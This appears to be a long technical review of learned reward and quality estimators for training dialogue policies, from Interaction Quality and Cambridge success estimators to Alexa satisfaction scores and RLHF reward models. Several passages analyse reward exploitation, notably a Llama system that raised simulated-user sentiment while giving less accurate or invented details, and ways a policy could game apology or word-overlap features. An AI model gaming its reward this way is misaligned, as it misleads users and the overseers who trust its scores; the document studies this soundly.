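In a separate experiment without reinforcement learning, they gave the predicted sentiment to a network that imitated the original system by choosing among 212 prompts. After a negative turn, the network sometimes chose a more helpful prompt that included an example of what the caller could say. The share of calls in which it chose the right prompt at every turn rose from 6.05% to 6.55%, or from 24 to 26 of the 397 test calls.

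Feng and colleagues tested their system with people in 2024. In a comparison with 253 valid ratings, users completed 91.7% of tasks with the emotional system and 79.8% with the ordinary one, and their average sentiment rating was 4.15 compared with 3.85. These results are encouraging, but the emotional system also recognised users' emotions and could sound apologetic or enthusiastic, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from the more considerate tone.

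### Interaction Quality from words alone

*Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) kept the IQ labels but replaced the recognition statistics with the words of the dialogue. Commercial speech recognisers often return only their best transcription, without the confidence values that earlier estimators needed, and text chatbots have no recogniser.

Her network turns each word into a list of 300 numbers, giving similar lists to words with similar uses. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, processes the words of each turn in both directions, and an attention mechanism weights the words and combines them into a summary of the turn. A second GRU processes these summaries in order and predicts the IQ score at the current turn.

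In a test that kept all turns of a call together, this network had a UAR of 0.55, compared with 0.54 for the BiLSTM that Ultes had trained on hand-chosen inputs. The gap was larger on weighted κ, at 0.74 against 0.65. The two tests used different data, which weakens Rojas-Barahona's conclusion that word-based networks outperform the older kind. She took the BiLSTM's scores from Ultes's paper, which used the 200 calls from 2006. Her own network had about 400 labelled calls, which doubled the training data, and most turns in the extra calls had the top score. A safer conclusion is that, on the bus line, words alone can predict IQ about as well as recognition statistics can.

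Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, did worse. One that summarised each turn separately reached a UAR of only 0.35, and one that read about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of the dialogue at once reached 0.47. Rojas-Barahona blames the small amount of labelled data and the length of the calls, which ran up to 6,590 tokens and did not fit in her machines' memory.

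### Policies trained on the word-based reward

She then put the GRU estimator's score into the R_IQ formula from 2017. Because the estimator needed text, she wrote templates that turned the actions of the simulated caller and the system into sentences. The usual error model changes the meaning of an input without changing its wording, so she ran the simulations without noise. She trained each policy on 1,000 dialogues and averaged the results over three runs.

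| Domain | Search criteria | Reward | Task success | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus line | 4 | Task success | 99% ± 1.4 | 6.5 |
| | | Word-based IQ | 99% ± 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Bus line | 6 | Task success | 81% ± 7.8 | 11.0 |
| | | Word-based IQ | 97% ± 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Cambridge restaurants | 3 | Task success | 99% ± 1.8 | not given |
| | | Word-based IQ | 44% ± 25.7 | not given |

The version with six criteria also asked for the neighbourhoods where the trip starts and ends. Here the IQ-trained policies completed the task much more often than the success-trained policies, a difference of 16 percentage points. They would have earned an average of 10.5 points under R_TS, compared with 5.2 for the policies trained on it. The success-trained policies had clearly not finished learning. This is probably because a policy early in training rarely completes a task with six criteria and so rarely earns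 the 20 points, while an IQ score can also distinguish better failed dialogues from worse ones. More training might close the gap. The difference also comes from only three runs, so the evidence for it is weaker than its size suggests. It is about three standard errors if the margins are standard deviations, but less than two if they are standard errors.

### Why the reward failed on restaurants

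In what Rojas-Barahona calls preliminary experiments, the word-based reward led to 44% success on the Cambridge restaurant system, which should have been easy because it had the fewest search criteria. The SVM and the BiLSTM, also trained only on bus calls, had both produced policies with 99% success there in Ultes's noise-free simulations.

Her explanation is that the older inputs do not depend on the subject of the conversation. A rejected input or a repeated question is a bad sign whether the caller wants a bus or a meal, so what an estimator learns about them from bus calls still applies elsewhere. What words indicate about quality does depend on the subject. A network trained on bus calls might learn that a call is going well when the system reads out a departure time, and badly when it asks again where the caller is leaving from. Neither happens in a restaurant call. The network has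 numbers for "Italian" and "phone number", but no labelled dialogues from which it could learn what they indicate about quality. It still produces a score from 1 to 5, which the policy receives with no indication that it is less reliable than a score for a bus call.

If the network gave every restaurant dialogue roughly the same score, rewards would differ only through the penalty per turn, and the policy would learn to finish quickly whether or not it had found a suitable restaurant. If the scores varied with irrelevant details of wording, the policy would learn to produce those details. The wide margin of 25.7 points suggests that the three runs ended very differently, as expected when the reward is only loosely connected to the task.

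Showing that a policy exploited the estimator requires evidence of high estimated scores as well as a low success rate, but Rojas-Barahona reports no estimated IQ for any of the policies. If the scores were nearly constant or random, the policy had nothing to exploit and failed to learn. If the failing policies' dialogues received high scores, the policies may have found wording that the estimator rated highly. She could have distinguished these cases by scoring the success-trained policies' dialogues with the same network. It would have been strong evidence of exploitation if the policies that succeeded 44% of the time had scored higher than those that succeeded 99% of the time.

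### When sentiment rises and success falls

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, reported both sentiment and task success. They trained a system based on Llama, an open language model, with a simulated user that reacted to each reply with a positive, neutral or negative emotion. Training on these emotions alone raised average sentiment from 0.342 to 0.404, on a scale from −1 to 1, but task success fell from 54.7% to 49.0%, and the system left out or invented details more often. With 3,000 test dialogues per version, the drop in task success is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the simulated user may react positively even to wrong or incomplete information.

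This is much closer to evidence of exploitation than the restaurant result, because the rewarded score rose while an independent measure fell. It is not proof, because the sentiment score was meant to predict users' feelings, and only real users could show whether those had improved. The effect also depended on the language model. With Phi-3.5, the same reward improved sentiment and raised success from 47.5% to 49.8%.

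The result is relevant to *RLVER* (2025), which describes training a language model for empathy with a simulated user's emotion score as the reward. The paper presents these scores as a way to avoid exploiting learned reward models. But a simulated user's emotions are still a prediction of how people would react, and Feng and colleagues' Llama system seems to have improved simulated emotions partly by giving less accurate information. When Feng and colleagues added a reward for task success, the same system reached 58.0% success and a sentiment of 0.352, both higher than before reinforcement learning.

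## Success estimators trained from user ratings at Cambridge, 2015–2018

Feng and colleagues could reward task success because their simulated user had a recorded goal. A system serving real callers has no record of their goals, and the Interaction Quality (IQ) researchers avoided this problem by choosing a different target. Other researchers at Cambridge kept task success as the target and trained estimators to predict it. Their first estimator learned from simulated dialogues. Their second learned from callers' ratings, which the system requested only when the estimator was uncertain.

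### Learning success from a simulator

In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) counted a call as successful if the system gave the caller everything they asked for about a venue that met their requirements. Calls from paid callers make poor training examples for this because the callers often forget part of their task. A simulated caller works through every item of its goal, so checking the outcome against that goal shows whether the system provided what the caller requested. Su and colleagues expected a network trained on such labels to recognise success in calls from people as well.

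Researchers at Cambridge collected 18,000 simulated dialogues, about half of them successful, from policies being trained from scratch. They represented each turn as 617 numbers: 21 for the type of the caller's utterance, 575 for the system's estimates of what the caller wanted, 20 for the system's action and one for the turn number.

The researchers compared a recurrent network, which made one prediction after the last turn, with a convolutional network. The convolutional network put the turns side by side in a grid and slid 50 filters along it, each of which responded to a particular pattern across consecutive turns. It kept only each filter's strongest response, so it predicted the outcome from 50 values however long the dialogue was.

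With 18,000 training dialogues, every version labelled more than 93% of the test dialogues correctly, even when the error rate in the test differed from the 15% used in training. The recurrent network was usually better, and it still performed well with only 1,000 training dialogues.

These tests used only simulated dialogues, which were probably easier to judge than real calls. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (2018), Su found that the number of turns alone strongly predicted success. Simulated successes were mostly short, while most simulated failures ran to the 30-turn limit. Real callers hang up when they lose patience, so their failed calls can be any length. Su warned that such differences between the training data and real callers might lead a policy towards an undesirable objective.

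The researchers tested the recurrent network as a reward by training three policies on its success estimates in live calls from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They trained three more with the group's older method, which kept only calls where the caller's success rating agreed with the objective check. After each policy had learned from 500 usable calls, they switched learning off and collected 600 more calls for evaluation.

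| Reward | Calls needed for 500 usable ones | Callers reporting success | Callers' rating of success (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's verdict, if it agreed with the objective check | about 850 | 84.9% ± 2.2 | 3.77 ± 0.09 |
| Recurrent network | 500 | 89.5% ± 1.7 | 3.94 ± 0.07 |

Both differences are only about one and a half standard errors. Su and colleagues' statement in the results that the network did at least as well as the older method is therefore safer than their conclusion that it performed slightly better. The network also used every call, while the older method discarded about 40%. Su and colleagues left out the objective success rates because callers often didn't follow their tasks. The group's 2011 experiment had shown that callers often fail to notice when a task is incomplete, so their verdicts can't establish that the new policies gave more people the right information.

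### Removing the restaurant-specific inputs

Most of the 617 inputs applied only to Cambridge restaurants. Vandyke, Su and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-domain dialogue success classifiers for policy training*, redesigned the inputs so that a network could estimate the success of dialogues in domains absent from its training data. Policies trained on these estimates in a new domain did only slightly worse than those trained with a network built for that domain. The researchers showed this first in simulation and then found similar results with paid callers.

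Su describes how the conversion works. For each search criterion s, such as price range, a single number replaces the full list of probabilities:

η(s) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) / log |V_s|

Here V_s is the set of possible values and p(v) is the probability that the caller wants value v. This number, the normalised entropy, is 0 when one value has probability 1, and 1 when all values are equally likely. For three price ranges with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, it is 0.36. The actions also omit their subject, so "ask for the price range" and "ask for the area" both become "ask". This leaves 74 numbers per turn for any domain with up to six search criteria.

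*Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) reports that the 74 inputs predicted success almost as well as the 617. But entropy measures only how certain the system is. It is just as low when the recogniser confidently mistakes "Italian" for "international" as when the recogniser hears correctly.

### Training the policy and the estimator together

In their 2016 paper, Su and colleagues avoided the need for a simulator by training the estimator on callers' ratings instead of simulated dialogues. The policy learned from the same calls at the same time.

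After each call, an encoder compresses the whole dialogue into 64 numbers by computing 64 numbers for every turn and averaging them over the dialogue. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, the type of network that Ultes later used to estimate IQ. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the inputs for every turn from these averages. The researchers trained both networks on 8,565 recorded calls, without success labels, to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the 64 numbers had to retain much of what happened in the dialogue.

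A Gaussian process then predicts whether the call succeeded. It gives the dialogue a score with mean μ and variance σ², and converts the score into a probability:

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose μ is 1.5. The probability of success is 91% if the estimator has been trained on many similar calls and σ² is 0.25, but 75% if there were few similar calls and σ² is 4.

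The similarity of two dialogues d and d′ depends on the distance between their 64-number vectors:

k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

The first term makes predictions similar for dialogues that are close together. The constant l sets how quickly a verdict's influence fades with distance, and p sets how widely the scores can vary. The second term represents noise in the verdicts, since two nearly identical calls can get opposite verdicts if, for instance, one caller forgot part of his task or answered carelessly. Without this term, the estimator would fit each verdict more closely, and a mistaken verdict would distort the predictions for similar calls more.

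The system asks the caller whether the call succeeded if the estimated probability of success is between 15% and 85%. In the example above, it would ask only in the second case. At the start of training it asks after every call, then narrows the range to 15–85% over the first 50 calls. Su had tried narrower ranges in simulation, which needed slightly fewer questions, but policies learned best with 15–85%.

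If the system asks the caller for a rating, the answer updates the estimator and determines the reward. Otherwise, the estimator's prediction determines the reward. In either case, the reward has the usual form, R_TS, and GP-SARSA updates the policy before the next call.

For a dialogue far from all the rated ones, the predicted probability of success returns to 50%, so the system asks the user for a rating. The estimator can thus get new ratings if the policy starts to behave in a new way, whereas the IQ estimators of 2017 and 2019 stayed fixed. This only works if the encoder gives the new dialogues vectors unlike those of the rated ones, and the encoder was trained on calls to earlier systems.

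### Results from live calls

Su and colleagues tested the method on the Cambridge restaurant line, which had about 150 venues and three search criteria. Paid callers phoned in with assigned tasks and answered the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The researchers trained three policies with each of four rewards. All policies trained on 500 calls, and those for two of the rewards continued to 850. The table shows the share of callers who reported success during training.

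| Reward | Verdicts used | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's verdict, if it agreed with the objective check | every call | 85.0% ± 2.1 | not tested |
| Recurrent network trained on 1,000 simulated dialogues | none | 89.0% ± 1.8 | not tested |
| Caller's verdict | every call | 90.7% ± 1.7 | 87.1% ± 1.0 |
| Joint estimator | when uncertain | 91.7% ± 1.6 | 90.9% ± 0.9 |

Policies trained with the joint estimator used about 150 user ratings each over 850 calls, 18% as many as policies trained on a rating from every call. They performed at least as well, which is the most convincing result of the experiment.

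The evidence that it led to better policies is weaker. Between calls 400 and 500, the last three methods did not differ significantly. In the later calls, the joint estimator had a significant advantage of 3.8 percentage points over using every verdict, which Su and colleagues suggest was due to the noise term. But the margins of error match those expected from 1,050 independent calls, so they don't account for differences between training runs, and there were only three runs per reward. The experiment also did not include a version without the noise term.

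The callers also gave verdicts in the other 2,096 calls, where the estimator didn't need them, since the researchers compared its predictions with those verdicts. The experiment therefore shows how few verdicts the method needs, but not whether unpaid callers would stay on the line to answer an occasional question.

### Confident mistakes

In those 2,096 calls, the estimator's prediction matched the caller's rating 95% of the time. Predicting success for every call would have matched 90% of the time. The estimator recognised almost all the successes but only 52% of the 204 failures. About 98 calls that callers had reported as failures therefore earned the policy 20 points.

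The system can't correct these mistakes by asking users for ratings, because it asks only when the estimated probability of success is below 85%, and these calls were above that. Su and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to the shortage of failures as the policies improved. The low rate did limited harm here, since fewer than 5% of the predicted rewards were wrong, but it could matter more if a policy learned to produce failed calls that the estimator confidently rates as successes. A simple check would have been to occasionally ask users to rate calls above the 85% threshold.

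In his thesis, Su tested whether it helped to choose when to ask users for ratings. He used a simulated caller that gave the wrong rating 35% of the time. One version of the system asked for a rating only when it was uncertain, while the other asked after every second dialogue. The first reached a success rate of about 93%, and the second levelled off lower. Su concluded that the uncertainty estimate had helped to select useful ratings.

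Mistaken user answers are another possible explanation. When the system asks the user, it uses the answer directly as the reward, and the noise term does not correct it. Asking after every second dialogue would therefore make about 17.5% of all rewards wrong. If the other version asked as rarely as in the live calls, mistaken answers would have affected only about 6% of its rewards. Comparing two versions that asked the same number of questions would have been a fairer test of which calls to ask about.

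Su also tried using a network's predictions to supplement the ordinary success reward. The network divided the expected total reward among the turns, and he added the change in value from one turn to the next as reward shaping. Ng and colleagues had proved that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so errors in the network could at worst slow learning. Policies improved faster at first, both in simulation and with callers. However, the method still needs the ordinary reward, which requires a way to tell whether the call succeeded.

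### Choosing between success and quality

Neither a success estimator nor an IQ estimator has access to the caller's goal when it scores a new call, but their training labels differ. An expert rating IQ can miss a misunderstanding when the call sounds smooth, while a program with access to a simulated caller's goal labels the same mistake a failure. A success network can therefore learn which kinds of dialogue tend to end with the wrong answer, such as those where the system never confirmed an uncertain request, though it can't identify every mistake. The joint estimator loses some of this advantage because callers often overlook failures.

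The success target has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how unpleasant the call was. If the estimator correctly predicted success, the clumsy call for expensive European food described at the start would still earn 13 points, compared with −7 under the IQ reward.

The IQ estimator needs fewer labelled dialogues than the success network (200, compared with about 1,000), but this matters less when the success network learns from a simulator. A program can label simulated dialogues automatically, so the main work is building the simulator. The joint estimator needs no simulator and few user verdicts, but its encoder needs thousands of recorded calls, which a new service would not have. It also starts without any verdicts for each new policy, whereas Ultes and colleagues trained their estimator on bus dialogues and reused it unchanged in other domains.

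Su and colleagues wrote that task success might be too simple a reward for many commercial systems, though they expected it to remain the main part of user satisfaction in most. This fits Ultes and Maier's later finding that a blend of success and IQ worked better than IQ alone. A success estimator could supply the success part of that blend for real callers.

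## Quality estimators on Amazon's Alexa

The callers in the Cambridge experiments were paid and had assigned tasks. People who talk to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, have their own reasons, and some only want to chat, so they have no task whose success can be predicted. A team at the University of Montreal trained chatbot policies on learned quality scores and had Alexa customers rate the results. Amazon's own researchers built much more accurate estimators, but the papers introducing them report no policy trained on the scores.

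### Rating single replies

In 2016 Amazon launched the Alexa Prize, a competition for universities to build a bot that could converse about popular topics. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2017) describes the Montreal entry. Some of its 22 response models filled in templates, and others retrieved or generated text. After each utterance the models proposed replies, and the policy usually chose among them. When a customer mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits" and "bye doggie".

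Mechanical Turk workers read the end of a conversation and rated four possible replies from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). They gave 199,678 ratings, of which 137,549 were used to train a scoring network. Its 1,458 inputs described the conversation and the reply, including which response model had produced it. On ratings held back for testing, the network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the workers'. A policy that always chose the highest-scoring reply picked one rated "poor" or "very poor" about 46% of the time, though sometimes there may have been no better reply available.

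Before training, Serban and colleagues changed some of the ratings by hand. Workers had often given high ratings to generic replies, which are acceptable once but annoying when repeated, and someone rating a single turn may not see the repetition. The researchers therefore lowered every 5 to a 4 for the four response models that workers overrated most, and subtracted a point from replies containing only very common words. Without this correction, a policy could have earned high scores by giving generic replies at every turn.

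### Predicting customers' ratings

Customers could also rate the whole conversation at the end. According to *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018), the competition asked them how much they would like to speak with the bot again, on a scale of 1 to 5. Serban and colleagues trained a second estimator to predict this rating and called it a "reward model". It averaged several linear regressions with 23 inputs, such as the scoring network's output, the number of turns so far, and whether the customer's last utterance was negative or confused.

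The researchers had 4,340 rated conversations and used a quarter for testing. The reward model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with customers' ratings, and its squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the average. The researchers blamed these weak results on the small amount of data and the many other influences on a rating, such as speech recognition errors, the customer's mood, or one misunderstanding just before the end. Training also labeled every turn with its conversation's final rating, so a good reply in a bad conversation counted as bad.

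The ratings themselves may be a poor measure of quality. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* found no correlation between them and users' explicit feedback. It used conversation length instead because longer conversations contained more turns with positive feedback. But longer conversations have more turns of every kind, so this is weak support for rewarding length.

### Policies tested on live customers

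Serban and colleagues trained five policies. One chose the reply with the highest predicted crowd rating. Another started from the same network but continued training on the reward model's predictions. Two used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes replies more likely if they earned a high reward in recorded conversations. One of these learned from customers' actual ratings and the other from the reward model's predictions.

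The fifth policy used Q-learning in a simulated conversation. Q-learning estimates the value of each reply, including its effect on later turns. The simulator classified the customer's last utterance by type (10 options), sentiment (three) and whether it was generic, giving 60 possible states. At each step, it drew a recorded conversation that matched the current state, and the policy chose a reply. The scoring network's prediction of the crowd rating became a reward between −2 and 2, and another model predicted the next state.

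In the first live test, from 29 July to 6 August 2017, the system assigned customers at random to one of these policies or to a simple rule, which used Amazon's question-answering service when it could and template replies otherwise. About 200 people rated each policy. Their ratings were an independent check on the scoring network, which had been trained on crowd workers' ratings.

| Policy | Source of the reward or score | Customers' rating (95% interval) | Length |
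|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | none | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 31.8 |
| Highest-scoring reply | crowd ratings | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 34.9 |
| Highest-scoring reply, retrained | reward model | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 27.8 |
| REINFORCE | customers' ratings | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 37.5 |
| REINFORCE | reward model | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 34.6 |
| Q-learning | predicted crowd ratings | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 30.3 |

The Q-learning policy scored significantly higher than the others on a one-tailed test. On a two-tailed test, its lead over the simple rule would fall just short of significance, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. Neither policy trained on the reward model did better than the rule, which is unsurprising because the model predicted ratings poorly.

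The researchers then ran two more tests comparing only the Q-learning policy and the REINFORCE policy trained on customers' ratings. REINFORCE scored higher in the second test (3.06 against 2.92), and Q-learning was slightly ahead in the third (3.06 against 3.03). Neither difference was significant. The researchers suggested that fewer children were using the bot as the school holidays ended, and that adults had less patience with the Q-learning policy's riskier replies, but chance is a simpler explanation. When the three tests are averaged, weighted by their precision, the two policies differ by about 0.01 points, with a margin of error of 0.13.

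*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) states in its abstract that the system performed "significantly better than other systems". The live tests support a weaker conclusion. REINFORCE tied with the simple rule in the first test, the only test that included the rule, and tied with Q-learning over all three. It is therefore doubtful whether any learned policy was better than the rule.

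Before the live tests, the researchers had used recorded conversations to predict a rating of 2.45 for REINFORCE and 2.08 for Q-learning, but REINFORCE's advantage disappeared when customers gave the ratings. The researchers had warned that this offline comparison favoured REINFORCE, because they had trained it to maximise the same estimate.

### Response Quality

Amazon's researchers needed a score for conversations that switch between subjects. A customer might ask for music, cancel an appointment and then ask about the weather. Expert Interaction Quality (IQ) labels were designed for calls about one task, and each label also reflects earlier turns, so a failed music request could lower the score of a good weather report.

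*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced Response Quality (RQ), which rates each response separately. A 1 means the system failed to understand the user's goal, a 3 means it partly satisfied the goal, and a 5 means it satisfied the goal completely. Annotators hear the whole conversation and take the user's next words into account. If the user immediately rephrases a request, for example, the response probably failed.

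*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) compares RQ with IQ. Eight users had 30 goals to achieve with Alexa. For half of the goals, they rated each response, and for the other half, they rated the interaction so far after every turn. Three annotators then rated the turns from the first half for RQ, and three others rated those from the second half for IQ. The table gives the results.

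| | Response Quality | Interaction Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Turns rated | 950 | 700 |
| Correlation between annotators | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with users' ratings | 0.76 | 0.32 |

The IQ figures in the earlier paper are slightly higher, at 0.26 and 0.36, but still low. The original IQ raters reached a correlation of 0.72 on bus calls, so the low agreement here is probably due more to the conversations than to IQ in general. Annotators had to decide where one interaction ended and an unrelated one began, since this determined which earlier turns counted. They agreed on these boundaries only slightly more often than chance (κ = 0.16). Practice matters for RQ too, as three novice annotators had a correlation of 0.75 on another set of turns.

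### Predicting Response Quality

Bodigutla and colleagues trained an estimator on RQ labels for turns from 26 Alexa domains, such as music, weather and film bookings. Of the 30,500 labelled turns, 90% came from domains that treat each request separately. The best method was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Its predictions had a linear correlation of about 0.79 with the labels in known domains and 0.67 in a new one, where the test covered only 200 turns. It detected unsatisfactory turns about as well in the new domain as in the old ones, so it mainly got worse at judging how good or bad a response was.

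The new inputs included whether the user rephrased the request, how many words the request and response shared, how popular the topic was among Alexa users, and whether the response contained an apology such as "sorry I don't know how to do that". The apology input was especially useful in the new domain, where the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.50 without it.

These inputs are reasonable for monitoring a system, but they would be risky if a policy were trained on the score. The policy could avoid apologising by giving an irrelevant answer, or increase the overlap by repeating the user's words. The estimator might still detect this if the user rephrased the request, but it might miss it if the user gave up.

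### Predicting turns and whole conversations together

A customer's opinion of a conversation depends on more than the average quality of the responses. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) trained one network to predict both experts' RQ labels and users' ratings of whole conversations. They used 3,129 conversations (20,167 turns) from 28 domains and two dialogue systems.

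A pretrained sentence encoder turned each request and response into 512 numbers. A BiLSTM, the type of network that Ultes had used for IQ, processed these numbers with other inputs and predicted an RQ score for every turn. An attention mechanism took a weighted average of the scores, and the network combined this average with a summary of the conversation to predict the user's rating.

Users' ratings are less consistent than experts' labels, so the network learned how much weight to give each kind of error:

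L = L_t / (2σ_t²) + L_d / (2σ_d²) + log σ_t + log σ_d

L_t and L_d are the mean squared errors for turns and dialogues, and σ_t and σ_d represent the noise in the two kinds of label. A larger σ reduces the weight of the corresponding error, and the logarithms stop the network from lowering the loss by making σ larger and larger. The learned noise was higher for users' ratings, as expected.

The joint model's predictions correlated at 0.70 with users' ratings. Bodigutla and colleagues highlight the improvement over gradient boosting (0.63) and a BiLSTM with attention (0.43). But that BiLSTM did not take the sentence encodings as input. A BiLSTM that did, but wasn't trained to predict turn scores, reached 0.66. Most of the gain over 0.43 therefore seems to come from the encodings, and the remaining 0.04 is within the margin of error.

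The paper also reports that attention gave more weight to unsatisfactory turns. The effect was slight in its 12-turn example, where weights ranged from 7.3% to 9.0%; equal weights would be 8.3%.

In another example, the system couldn't book a table at the first restaurant the user named and found nothing available at the second. The model predicted a rating of 2.3, but the user gave the conversation a 4. A policy rewarded with the model's prediction would learn to avoid conversations like this one, which the user's own rating would have reinforced.

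### Whether Amazon trained a policy on the scores

Both 2019 papers on Response Quality (RQ) end with a plan to try the estimator as a reward for reinforcement learning. The 2020 paper suggests using its separate turn-level model to optimise policies during live use. None of the three papers trains a policy, and no later published Alexa experiment appears to have used the RQ estimator as the reward.

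Other Alexa estimators from 2020 also served to measure quality. Ling and Yao used the user's request, Alexa's reply and the user's next request to classify whether the reply was defective. They noted that a complete but wrong answer is hard to detect if the user gives up without rephrasing. In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020) had Alexa occasionally ask, "Did I answer your question?" They combined 1.3 million of these feedback data points with 500,000 expert annotations. In a sample of 4,729 yes-or-no answers, users and annotators agreed 97.4% of the time. Agreement was this high partly because Alexa could not ask users who had interrupted it, who were often dissatisfied.

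*Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022) is the closest published case of an Alexa policy trained on estimated satisfaction. The policy chose which Alexa skill, or app, should handle a request. Its reward combined user feedback with the output of machine-learning models that the paper doesn't identify, and the paper cites RQ only as related work. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (2022) also used a reward based on satisfaction metrics for this kind of decision.

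Kachuee and colleagues limited how far each update could depart from the existing policy. If the new policy agreed with the old one on a share κ of requests of a certain type, and the required minimum was m, they sent a share

(m − κ) / (1 − κ)

of those requests to a model that imitated the old policy. With 80% agreement and a minimum of 90%, half of the requests would go to the imitator. This protected customers from sudden changes, including any caused by errors in the reward.

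In a live test with about 6 million customers, four weekly versions of the policy generally increased the average reward, although the fourth did worse than the third. This was the same kind of satisfaction reward that the researchers had used for training. Unlike the Montreal test, this one did not include a separate customer rating to show whether satisfaction had also risen.

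## How far these estimators anticipated modern reward models

Su and colleagues called their joint estimator a "reward model" in 2016, and Serban and colleagues used the term for one of their estimators in 2017. Developers of language models now use it for a network that scores text, and they often train this network on comparisons instead of ratings. Dialogue researchers used their estimators in the same basic way, but to train much simpler policies.

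### A reward model for summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. A language model writes one token at a time, so the model is the policy and each token is an action. The researchers started with a model trained to imitate summaries written by the people who posted. They then showed hired labellers a post with two summaries and asked which was better. Their published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

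The reward model starts as a copy of this language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single score, r, instead of the next token. Its training assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one summary to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games from people's choices between short video clips. The paper compares the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

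Suppose summary A has a score of 1.5 and summary B has 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer A. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 points to every score would not change the predictions or the loss. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the original authors' summaries averaged zero.

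The score then serves as the reward for the whole summary, much as a single estimate at the end of a call determined most of R_IQ. The full reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy writes that summary, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model does. With β = 0.1, a summary loses 0.3 points if the policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model is.

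Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to encourage the policy to keep trying varied summaries and to discourage text that differs too much from what the reward model saw in training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had used the same penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and expected incoherent text without it.

Labellers preferred the trained 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the original authors' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that had learned only by imitation.

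### Ratings and comparisons

Most of the dialogue researchers asked people to rate or judge a single dialogue, turn or reply. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried ratings, from 1 to 10, but gave them up. Two good labellers might rank texts the same way but use different parts of the scale, and their standards tended to shift as the policy's writing changed. The Interaction Quality (IQ) raters also used different parts of the scale but largely agreed on the order, which is all that comparisons would have recorded.

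One dialogue group trained on rankings five years before Christiano and colleagues. In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) sought a reward for a program that listens attentively while a person talks. They used 1,259 conversations between people, which Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues had collected for an earlier system that learned from satisfaction ratings. Two annotators who had not taken part in the conversations rated each one from 1 to 7 according to how well they would have felt listened to.

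Sugiyama and colleagues objected to using such ratings directly as rewards. A rating of 6 is better than a 3, but not necessarily twice as good, and another annotator might have given a 4. They therefore kept only which conversation in each pair was rated higher. This took no extra work from the annotators, and 700 rated conversations yielded 149,515 training pairs. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the reward for each step of a conversation and uses it to rank the conversations. It then adjusts the rewards to correct the pairs it ranked in the wrong order, and repeats.

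Scores learned from one annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.20 with the other annotator's ratings, close to the 0.21 between the two annotators and better than the 0.07 from using ratings directly as rewards. The comparison with the annotators favors the method, though, because they hardly agreed with each other. On conversations that both had rated similarly, the method's correlation was 0.36 and the annotators' was 0.82. All these tests used recorded conversations, so nobody talked to a system trained on the learned reward.

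Other dialogue researchers knew about comparisons but chose not to collect them. In 2012, El Asri and colleagues discussed an earlier method in which an evaluator picks the better of two policies. They noted that numerical scores let them fit a reward directly. Su and colleagues agreed that people are better at comparing than at scoring, but considered comparisons too costly. They cited Sugiyama and colleagues as an example, mistakenly writing that users had ranked pairs of dialogues in that work. Sugiyama and colleagues had calculated the pairs from existing ratings.

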